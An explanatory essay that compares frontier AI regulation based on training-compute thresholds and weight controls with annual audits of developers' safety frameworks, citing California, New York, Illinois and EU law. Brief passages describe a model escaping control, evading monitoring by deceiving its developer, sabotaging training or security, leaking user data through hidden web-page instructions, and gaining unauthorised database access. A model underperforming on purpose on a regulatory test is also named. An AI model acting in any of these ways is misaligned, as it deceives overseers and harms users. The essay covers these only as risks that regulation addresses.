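# Regulating AI developers by auditing their safety practices, compared with compute and model thresholds

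## Rules that attach to a model and rules that attach to a company

Frontier AI regulation consists of the enacted and proposed laws that govern the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the few companies that train them. Its main concern is catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or cause property losses above $1 billion. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

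Model-based rules apply because of a property of an AI model, usually the amount of computation used to train it, while entity-based rules apply because of a property of the company, such as its revenue or its spending on AI research. The European Union's AI Act starts with model-based rules, and the American state laws combine the two approaches. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor every year.

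Rules can also attach to uses. In 2025, Texas legislators considered HB 1709, which would have required impact assessments from businesses using AI in decisions about hiring, banking or insurance. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that use-based rules are poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because a model may develop a dangerous tendency during training, and the eventual user has little ability to detect it.

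### Frontier models and training compute

A "frontier" model can be defined relatively, as one at or beyond the current cutting edge, or absolutely, as one above some fixed level of risk, however dated it has become. Toner and Fist drew this distinction in a 2023 report on a series of workshops about regulating frontier systems, and they thought the relative definition more workable for regulation. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also defines frontier systems relatively, as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

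A statute needs a quantity that officials can count, and most use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. The law review article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks.

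Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute. The first is N, the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. The second is D, the number of tokens in the training data, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the model first runs forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter, or 2N. A backward pass then works out how to adjust each parameter, and it costs about twice as much, or 4N. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the resulting figure of roughly 6N operations per training token. Over the whole training run:

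C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Each token requires 6 × 4 × 10^11 = 2.4 × 10^12 operations, so the total is 2.4 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25.

The example model falls between the two best-known legal thresholds. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the EU Act presumes "high-impact capabilities" in any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The example model's developer would have all these duties in Europe. The model would be below California's threshold by a factor of nearly three, so that model alone would not give its developer any obligations under SB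 53.

The formula gives a usable rough estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model of about this size, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple version and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation that allows for long training texts, a gap of about 6 percent. For models that use only part of their network for each token, N should include only the active parameters. A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40 percent of peak, a cluster of that size would need about nine weeks to train the example model.

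A developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, so a compute rule can apply before the model exists. SB 53 covers a company that has started training a model and intends to exceed the compute threshold. The law also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which many published estimates leave out, so two people can give different totals for the same model without either making an arithmetic error.

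Training produces the model's weights, the learned values of its parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run or alter the model, so some rules cover how a company stores and guards them.

The other relevant document is the safety framework, in which a developer explains how it assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. Large developers began publishing these frameworks before any statute required them to. SB 53 calls the document a "frontier AI framework" and lists ten subjects it must address, including capability thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from internal deployment (the company's own use of its models).

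### The trigger and the content

Arguments about frontier rules often conflate a rule's trigger, which determines the developers it covers, with its content, which is what those developers must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat the two separately, which gives four combinations of trigger and content.

| | Duties about particular models | Duties about the company's practices |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger: a property of the model** | EU AI Act: the provider of a model above 10^25 FLOP must evaluate that model | Illinois SB 315: a developer with a model above a compute line, and revenue above $500 million, must undergo a yearly outside audit |
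| **Trigger: a property of the company** | Possible rule: a developer spending over $1 billion a year on AI research must publish a specification of how each of its public models should behave | Possible rule: the same developer must appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board |

The two rules in the bottom row are illustrations from Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not endorse any particular set of duties and offer the $1 billion figure only as sample language. The top row is enacted law, which fits the table less neatly. Some of the EU's duties, such as cybersecurity, concern the company. The Illinois trigger is a hybrid, since FMG Law's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes a compute test for "frontier developers" and an additional revenue test for the "large" ones that carry many of the key duties. California's ban on silencing or punishing employees who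 report catastrophic dangers is a clearer example of a compute trigger for a rule about the company, because it applies to every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue.

The legislative history of SB 53 is good evidence that whom a law covers and what it requires can change independently. According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025), an earlier version would have required independent audits starting in 2030. Legislators dropped the audits in response to opposition. In the same set of changes, they excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million. They therefore relied more on compute to decide who was covered, but required less of the companies they covered. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois act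 as modelled substantially on the California and New York laws, but Illinois added an audit requirement. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement a year later.

"Audits rather than thresholds" therefore combines two proposals, one about what triggers regulation and one about what regulation requires. A legislature could address the concern that training compute is a poor guide to danger by using research spending as the trigger instead, without changing the duties. If the concern is that testing models overlooks stolen research secrets or sabotage by an insider, it could require company audits and keep its compute threshold. The two sides disagree less than the slogan implies. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, which favours thresholds, treats them as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and leaves open what the scrutiny consists of. Ball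 and Ramakrishnan, who favour company triggers, accept a compute trigger with company-wide duties as a possible intermediate step, though they expect it to keep some of the drawbacks of counting compute.

A law with a company trigger still has to define a model if any of its duties fall due at each release. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report whenever a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, and each large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by having companies disclose at regular intervals and before any major decision that adds risk, however the company labels the decision. California does something similar for internal deployment by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their risk assessments every three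 months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

### Testing, auditing, certifying and licensing

Four kinds of outside check come up often in this field, and writers sometimes confuse them. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that, before each release, staff will test whether the model gives expert-level help in making a biological weapon, and a named executive will review the results and sign off.

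Testing, or evaluation, examines the model. An outside tester would give it questions and tasks and report how much help it gave. The result applies to one version of one model, under the conditions of the test.

An audit examines the company. In a compliance audit, the auditor asks whether staff ran the promised tests, whether they ran them on the version the company released, and whether the executive saw the results before signing. FMG Law describes this kind of audit in the Illinois bill, where the auditor verifies compliance with the developer's own framework. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor asks the harder question of whether the remaining risk would be acceptably low if everyone followed the framework exactly. A developer could pass the compliance audit and fail the adequacy assessment, for instance by faithfully running a test too easy to reveal anything.

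Both differ from self-reporting, which most existing rules rely on. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) draws this contrast with the California and New York laws and parts of the EU Act, under which developers generally assess their own risks and disclose what they find.

Certification goes further than an audit. An approved body formally states that the developer meets a specified standard, and customers, insurers, courts and others can rely on that statement without reading the evidence behind it. A legislature can attach benefits to certification. The benefit that recurs in AI proposals is a legal safe harbour, which shields a certified company from some kinds of liability.

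A licence is permission from the government. A developer without a required licence cannot lawfully proceed, whereas one with a bad audit normally can unless the law attaches some consequence to the finding. Ball and Ramakrishnan place nuclear power at the licensing end of the range, where each site needs an operating licence and is inspected continuously. In their workshop report, Toner and Fist listed licences to train frontier systems among the ideas that would be difficult to implement at the time, partly because agencies lacked AI expertise, and mandatory external audits among those worth investigating further.

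The checks can be stacked. An auditor may commission tests, and a government could make a certificate a condition of a licence.

### Prescribing actions, outcomes or a plan

Each of these checks needs a standard, and the law can supply it in different ways. One way is to prescribe actions. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring developers to fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Compliance with such a rule is fairly easy to verify, but the technique may be out of date within a few years, and the company would still have to use it.

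A law can prescribe outcomes and leave the method to the company. One part of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came close to this. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and let the attorney general seek damages when a developer's failure led to such harm. Officials can measure outcomes and compare companies when harms are frequent, but a company's record is nearly useless for judging its risk of catastrophe, because a company that has had no disasters may have been either careful or lucky.

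The law can also require a company to make a plan and follow it. Scholars of regulation call this management-based regulation. SB 53 is a clear example because it requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state specifies which subjects the framework must cover but sets few standards for how well it must address them. According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The enacted statute also contains some ordinary prescriptions, such as a deadline for reporting critical safety incidents of 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

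Rules also differ in how specific they are. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum from broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") to detailed testing protocols. They recommend starting near the broad end, with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and becoming more specific as knowledge improves. They assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, which is a reason to let companies write their own plans under management-based rules. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, which is a reason to have someone else check those plans.

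### The four positions

Supporters of model-based rules want duties such as testing, reporting and security to begin when a model meets a measurable condition, chiefly one based on its training compute or how its weights are handled. Supporters of company audits want outside auditors to check regularly whether a developer follows its own safety framework, and some would also replace the compute trigger with one based on company spending. Advocates of private certification want the government to license private independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would assess developers against a standard and certify those that meet it. Certified developers might receive a legal safe harbour in return. Advocates of direct government review want public officials to test the models or examine developers' safety practices themselves.

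## The case for rules based on training compute and model weights

Supporters of compute thresholds start from the problem that a government trying to catch a dangerous capability early has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, focuses on "anticipated" risks from capabilities that current models lack but their successors may soon have, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. The essay proposes testing only the most advanced models and using training compute to find them, because the leading language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

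*Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains why compute might indicate risk. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of the error in its predictions. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Scaling laws describe the effect of compute on loss well, but loss predicts particular capabilities less reliably, and the danger also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", and Hooker (2024) questions whether it is a useful one.

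The loose link between compute and capability is also a reason to watch the largest models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law review article from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on arithmetic, then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If abilities can appear this suddenly, developers are most likely to be surprised by the models they train at a new scale. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but the article argues that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

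None of these authors would use compute alone to decide whether a company may release a model. Transformer proposes that developers test every model above the threshold and that the government restrict a model only if the tests find something dangerous. Heim and Koessler add that the more burdensome a duty is, the more precise the measure that triggers it should be. On their view, crossing a compute threshold can justify requiring a developer to notify the government, test the model and take a few precautions such as guarding the weights. The developer should be able to drop the precautions if the model proves harmless. They compare this to ecological risk assessment at the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the risk closely only if it does.

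### The practical advantages of counting compute

Developers can calculate training compute in advance, so a company that expects to cross the threshold can secure its weights from the first day of training. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model, and by then the developer has spent most of the money and the weights may already be worth stealing.

Officials can also count training operations without judging how dangerous a model is. Capability tests are much harder to use as a legal trigger. Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score, researchers disagree about which tests to use, and it is far easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. A company could also train a model to do badly on the test that triggers regulation. A company could avoid a compute threshold by using less compute, but with the same methods, its model would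 be weaker.

Outsiders can check the count, at least roughly, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. Suppose a developer's bill shows 20 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Even if every chip ran at full speed, the total would be:

20,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer cannot have reached 10^26 operations on those chips, and the official can establish this without seeing the data, the model's design or its weights. If the bill were for 70 million hours, the maximum would be 2.5 × 10^26, and the likely figure, at 40 percent of peak speed, would be about 10^26. The official would then have good reason to ask for the developer's own calculation.

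This check depends on seeing all the bills. Toner and Fist point out that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, and that many people respond by splitting large transactions into smaller ones. A developer could similarly spread a run across several cloud companies, and one with its own data centre would have no outside bill. Chip records might fill part of the gap, since TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Transformer considers a secret frontier run very unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of getting caught. That is a reasonable answer to outright concealment, but *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also predicts creative accounting, against which the argument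 is less convincing, especially since the industry has no standard way to measure training compute.

Compute thresholds also exempt small developers automatically, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final run costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. They use a low rental price and leave out the cost of staff and earlier experiments. In *Ninety-five theses on AI*, the economist Samuel Hammond calls using compute thresholds to select companies for testing and disclosure "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets". He argues that these duties are not a meaningful barrier to entry for anyone who can afford a $100 million training run.

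Transformer makes the same point against the critics. If a government measured every model's dangerous capabilities directly instead of using thresholds, each startup would have to pay for long and expensive tests, mostly on models that obviously pose no such danger. The number of models a threshold covers depends heavily on where it is set. When the law review article appeared, more than 200 models exceeded 10^23 operations and no known model exceeded 10^26.

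### The federal order and the California bill

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* identifies Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, as the first working example of a compute threshold. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report to the government any current or planned training above those levels, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model.

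The order did not require companies to run those tests, but Heim and Koessler think it pushed them towards testing, since a company with no results to report would look irresponsible. The order's legal basis was the Defense Production Act. Hammond considered the Act an appropriate tool for requiring disclosures, even from people who doubt that dangerous AI is near, because it keeps the government's options open.

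The general threshold was meant for future models. As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, although researchers had estimated that one biological model exceeded the lower threshold. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. The order lasted less than fifteen months, which was too short to show whether officials could verify what companies told them.

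California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, used the same figure of 10^26 operations. Legislators later added that the training compute also had to cost more than $100 million. Using more than 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model would have created a new covered model, while fine-tuning with less compute would have produced only a "derivative" of the old one.

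Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so the bill's $100 million condition would have limited it to runs of at least about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. As chips improve, $100 million buys more compute, so this effective threshold would have risen without any decision by the legislature. Smaller developers would have stayed exempt, but the bill would have covered fewer models at any given level of compute.

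When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks". Transformer replied that nobody can evaluate a model's actual risks without testing it, and that the government needs some way to decide which models to test. This argument supports the executive order better than it supports SB 1047, because the order required only reports, whereas the bill would have used the threshold to impose a duty of care.

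### Controls on model weights

Rules on model weights control the file that contains a trained model. The main American example is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued on January 13, 2025 by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office. It added a new category, 4E091, to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. The category covered the weights of advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) above a compute threshold. The bureau's reasons included the danger that advanced models would help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and support powerful cyberattacks. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* notes that these would have been the first export controls on model weights.

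No company ever had to comply. Two days before the compliance date of May 15, 2025, the bureau announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* describes this as the start of a process, with a formal notice and a replacement rule to follow. More than a year later, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) still referred to the category as one the bureau was not enforcing.

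Even so, the rule shows what a control on weights could add to a company audit. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to a foreign cloud company, which then passes a copy to another business. An auditor can check how the developer stored the weights and whether it chose its customer carefully, but has no authority over the other business, which never adopted the developer's safety framework. Export controls can require a licence for the original export, for a later "reexport" to another country and for some transfers within a country, so they bind whoever holds the weights. A thief would ignore these requirements, so preventing theft still depends on the developer's security, which an auditor can examine.

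This kind of control fails once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download and copy them. According to the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the developer can't take the weights back or see what users do with them, and users can remove the safeguards through fine-tuning. Reddie says the 2025 rule exempted open models because published weights can't be contained. The exemption was practical, but it put the burden on developers who kept their weights private, and a developer could have avoided the control entirely by publishing them.

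The federal government seems to have made a similar choice in 2026. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the administration's voluntary system for reviewing new models leaves out open-weight ones. The article suggests this is likely because a review achieves little if users can strip out the safeguards, and because the administration wants American companies to release more open models. Compute thresholds have the advantage that they can apply before publication, when testing can still affect the decision to release. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that open models may warrant a lower threshold for some duties, since others can train them further and nobody can recall them.

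Weight controls also miss most ordinary use of closed models, because customers send requests to a model on the developer's servers and the weights stay there. The Commerce Department tried to control this kind of access on June 12, 2026, when it told Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners for one of the models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the department had lifted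 the controls entirely by June 30.

The order shows that officials can act against a particular model very quickly. However, its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the department had previously treated remote access to software as outside export control, and a customer sued. The order was also unpredictable. The 2025 rule gave companies about 120 days to prepare, whereas Anthropic could not have known from any published threshold that its models would need a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control based on them, which would restore predictability, one of the main benefits of a compute threshold.

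### Keeping a threshold up to date

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules based on a model's characteristics "may quickly become out of date". The Institute for Law and AI uses the term "governance misspecification problem" for the general danger that a law relies on a convenient proxy that later stops working. Supporters of compute thresholds accept that this can happen, and usually propose letting a regulator change the threshold.

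It is less obvious which way the number should move. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in training has grown about fourfold a year and that the price of compute halves roughly every 2.1 years. If all three trends held, a threshold that began at 10^26 operations, with a run at that level costing $70 million, could end up in very different places after three years:

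| Aim | Threshold after three years | Cost of a run at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the same level of capability | 6 × 10^24 | about $1.6 million |
| Leave the number alone | 10^26 | about $26 million |
| Keep pace with the largest models | 6.4 × 10^27 | about $1.7 billion |

A regulator that lowers the threshold to keep covering the same capabilities will soon be regulating startups and university laboratories. If it instead raises the threshold to follow the largest models, small developers will stay exempt, but the rules will stop covering capabilities that were a concern three years earlier. Heim and Koessler recognise this tension, and add that the threshold might need to fall at most as fast as algorithms improve, and perhaps more slowly, because society may get better at defending itself against a given capability. Transformer proposes raising the threshold whenever tests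 at a new level of compute find nothing dangerous, but does not settle how to set it in the long term.

Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce to update its threshold regularly, and SB 1047 would have given a California agency similar authority. Heim and Koessler recommend checking the threshold at least every couple of months. Ordinary federal rulemaking is too slow for that, since agencies usually have to take public comments before a rule takes effect. The law review article therefore suggests that Congress let the agency change the threshold first and take comments afterwards. Neither provision got a real test, because the order was revoked and SB 1047 was vetoed.

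Supporters also propose adding other criteria. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, suggested that training compute might matter less than before. In response, Transformer proposes counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for producing answers. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total, but that reasoning holds only while later training stays small. Some researchers would count "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as economists adjust prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

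Various versions of SB 1047 also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the compute threshold. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge" but defends it as necessary in a fast-moving industry. The provision would cover an efficient model that falls below the compute threshold, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply. Hammond supports compute thresholds only "as a temporary measure", so he needs to show only that they work until something better is available.

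## The case for auditing companies against their own safety frameworks

A compute threshold, even a perfectly up-to-date one, can only identify the models that deserve a closer look. Officials can't learn from it how a company guards its research secrets, vets its staff or uses a model before release. Ball and Ramakrishnan base their case for regulating companies on these gaps. In their July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, they argue that a frontier AI statute should cover the large developers themselves and address the risks of everything those developers do, including activities that have little to do with any particular model.

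### Risks that a model test would miss

Suppose a developer discovers a training method that makes models far more powerful, and a foreign government steals it to train a powerful model of its own. The developer's models could pass every safety test, because the danger came from the company's failure to protect the method. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe similar failures elsewhere in a company. A developer might neglect to vet new employees, one of whom sabotages the internal systems on which safety depends, or it might quietly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such failures. Legislators could try to regulate dangerous algorithms directly, but they would have to describe in advance what makes an algorithm dangerous, and the description might itself reveal secrets.

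Other risks come from combining models. One of a developer's models might be a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous biological knowledge, while another, much weaker model has that knowledge. Each could look acceptable alone, but letting them work together could create a serious risk. A developer might also run hundreds of small models in parallel, each trained with too little compute to reach any threshold.

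Internal deployment raises a related difficulty. If a developer uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the model and partly on the strategies, staff and other software the company uses with it. A rule that applies at release would take effect too late, or never if the company doesn't release the model to the public.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. No test of a model could reveal a stolen algorithm, a saboteur or an abolished committee. But a model-based rule could require developers to test their models in combination. It would be harder to know which combinations exist, because an outsider can learn that only with access to the company.

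Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that failures spread inside a company. If a model with aims its developer never intended helps train later models or monitor the company's computer security, it could damage systems that were sound before. They therefore compare AI developers with financial institutions. American law regulates medicines mainly product by product, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory seldom makes that drug more dangerous. A failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, which is a reason to regulate the whole bank. An AI model in wide use constantly faces new attacks, such as hidden instructions on a web page that make it reveal a user's data, so someone has to keep monitoring for them.

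The comparison with banks works well for models that run on the developer's own servers, where the company can change the model or its safeguards at any time. It works less well for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### A trigger that rewards developers for not looking

Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law would create "quite perverse incentives" if it regulated developers once their models showed a dangerous ability, rather than using proxies such as compute and revenue. A developer that tested its model thoroughly and found that it could help an amateur make a pathogen would come under the law, while a developer with an equally dangerous model that ran no such tests would not. Every developer would then have a legal reason to investigate and disclose less, even though the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these dangers.

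The objection matters especially to Ball and Ramakrishnan because they think the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to reduce uncertainty. Researchers disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them, and a law that applied only after someone had settled those questions could not help to settle them. In a note, they allow that a capability trigger might be reasonable for models that clearly show highly dangerous abilities, though they would draft it with caution. The objection doesn't apply to compute thresholds, since a developer can't reduce its training compute by declining to run a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute thresholds for other reasons, and would base the threshold on research spending instead.

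A law can cover a company without requiring anyone to audit it. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what regulation should require, partly because they may disagree with each other about it, and they mention independent auditors only as one of several possibilities. A developer might have to engage auditors for decisions that its own risk protocols, or those of its competitors, classify as especially risky. That is a different duty from a yearly audit of compliance. Their paper is therefore good support for regulating companies as a whole, but the case for audits also needs an argument about what standard the law should set and who should check that companies meet it.

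### Principles first, under close oversight

Schuett and colleagues make much of that argument in their 2024 chapter on principles and rules. Specific rules go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes, while broad principles cost more to enforce and leave developers less sure of what they have to do. They recommend starting with principles, but with close oversight by regulators and third parties, and they urge the government to build up its own expertise urgently. Some requirements could still be specific from the start.

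Without close oversight, holding companies to their own safety frameworks would amount to self-regulation. If a rule requires developers to run a named test, an official can check whether they ran it. But a principle that AI systems should be safe has no definite meaning until someone examines what a particular company has done and decides whether it was enough. That requires access to the company's records, not only its published framework.

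The recommendation rests on seven assumptions. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers are good at inventing safety practices but have divergent incentives, that the risks are changing quickly and nobody understands them well, that many safety practices are new, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions might prefer more detailed rules.

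The case depends mostly on the claim that regulators are better at assessing safety rules than at drafting them, which is open to doubt. An official who doesn't know enough to design a good test for bioweapon assistance may not recognise a bad one. Assessment is probably still easier, because the official can question the company about its reasoning and compare several developers' methods. But this helps only if the official, or an auditor the official trusts, sees the evidence.

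### Trust but verify

A California working group reached a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Rishi Bommasani, Scott Singer and colleagues, June 2025), which outlined an approach known as "trust but verify". A later Carnegie report on putting the approach into practice, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), presents it as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious harm.

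The proposed solution is a law that would produce the missing evidence. The government would trust developers, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies would then check the companies' claims about the risks and about how well their practices work. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues think this has become more necessary since 2025. They point to models that have found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

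Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on its advisory group, has since joined OpenAI. The report proposes trusting the industry, so these moves are relevant to how far to rely on developers, but they don't make its argument wrong.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes, update them every year, but it does not require independent auditors to check their compliance. Officials have to rely on incident reports, risk summaries from developers, and employees who report problems. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California will need a stronger system of evaluation and assessment.

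Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm's earlier alert, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), had listed a yearly independent audit among the act's duties. The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that New York requires no such audit, so the amendments seem to have removed the requirement.

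The final New York law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department could use this power to move from general duties to specific ones, as Schuett and colleagues recommend, without waiting for a new statute.

### Who and what the Illinois act covers

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that California's legislators had abandoned a year earlier. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. OpenAI endorsed the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that on the day of the House vote, the company also published a governance framework designed to match the requirements of all three states. The endorsement suggests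 that at least one leading developer thinks it can tolerate a yearly audit, but it isn't evidence that the audits will find much.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same two tests as California's SB 53. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under the same control.

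Neither state therefore regulates developers based on company characteristics alone. A company with $50 billion in revenue is not covered by either law until it starts training a model above the compute threshold.

Law firms describe the Illinois start dates differently. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) mentions a delay only for the audits, while one passage in Davis Wright Tremaine's alert reads as if transparency reports and incident reports also wait until 2028. The statute takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives a later date only for the framework and the audit:

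| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | Every frontier developer; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Every frontier developer | January 1, 2027 |
| File a disclosure statement naming owners and contacts, and pay a fee | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
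| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Write, publish and comply with a safety framework | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, whichever is later |

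During 2027, Illinois requires large developers to summarise in their transparency reports the risk assessments they made under their frameworks, but does not yet require them to have frameworks. California already requires frameworks, so the gap should matter little in practice.

The 90-day rule gives companies newly covered by the law time before they must hire an auditor. Suppose a frontier developer earns $400 million in 2027 and $600 million in 2028. It becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and needs a framework from that day, but its duty to hire an auditor begins on April 1.

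Every frontier developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model. Developers must also report cases where a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly also protects employees responsible for managing such risks when they report dangers or violations. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

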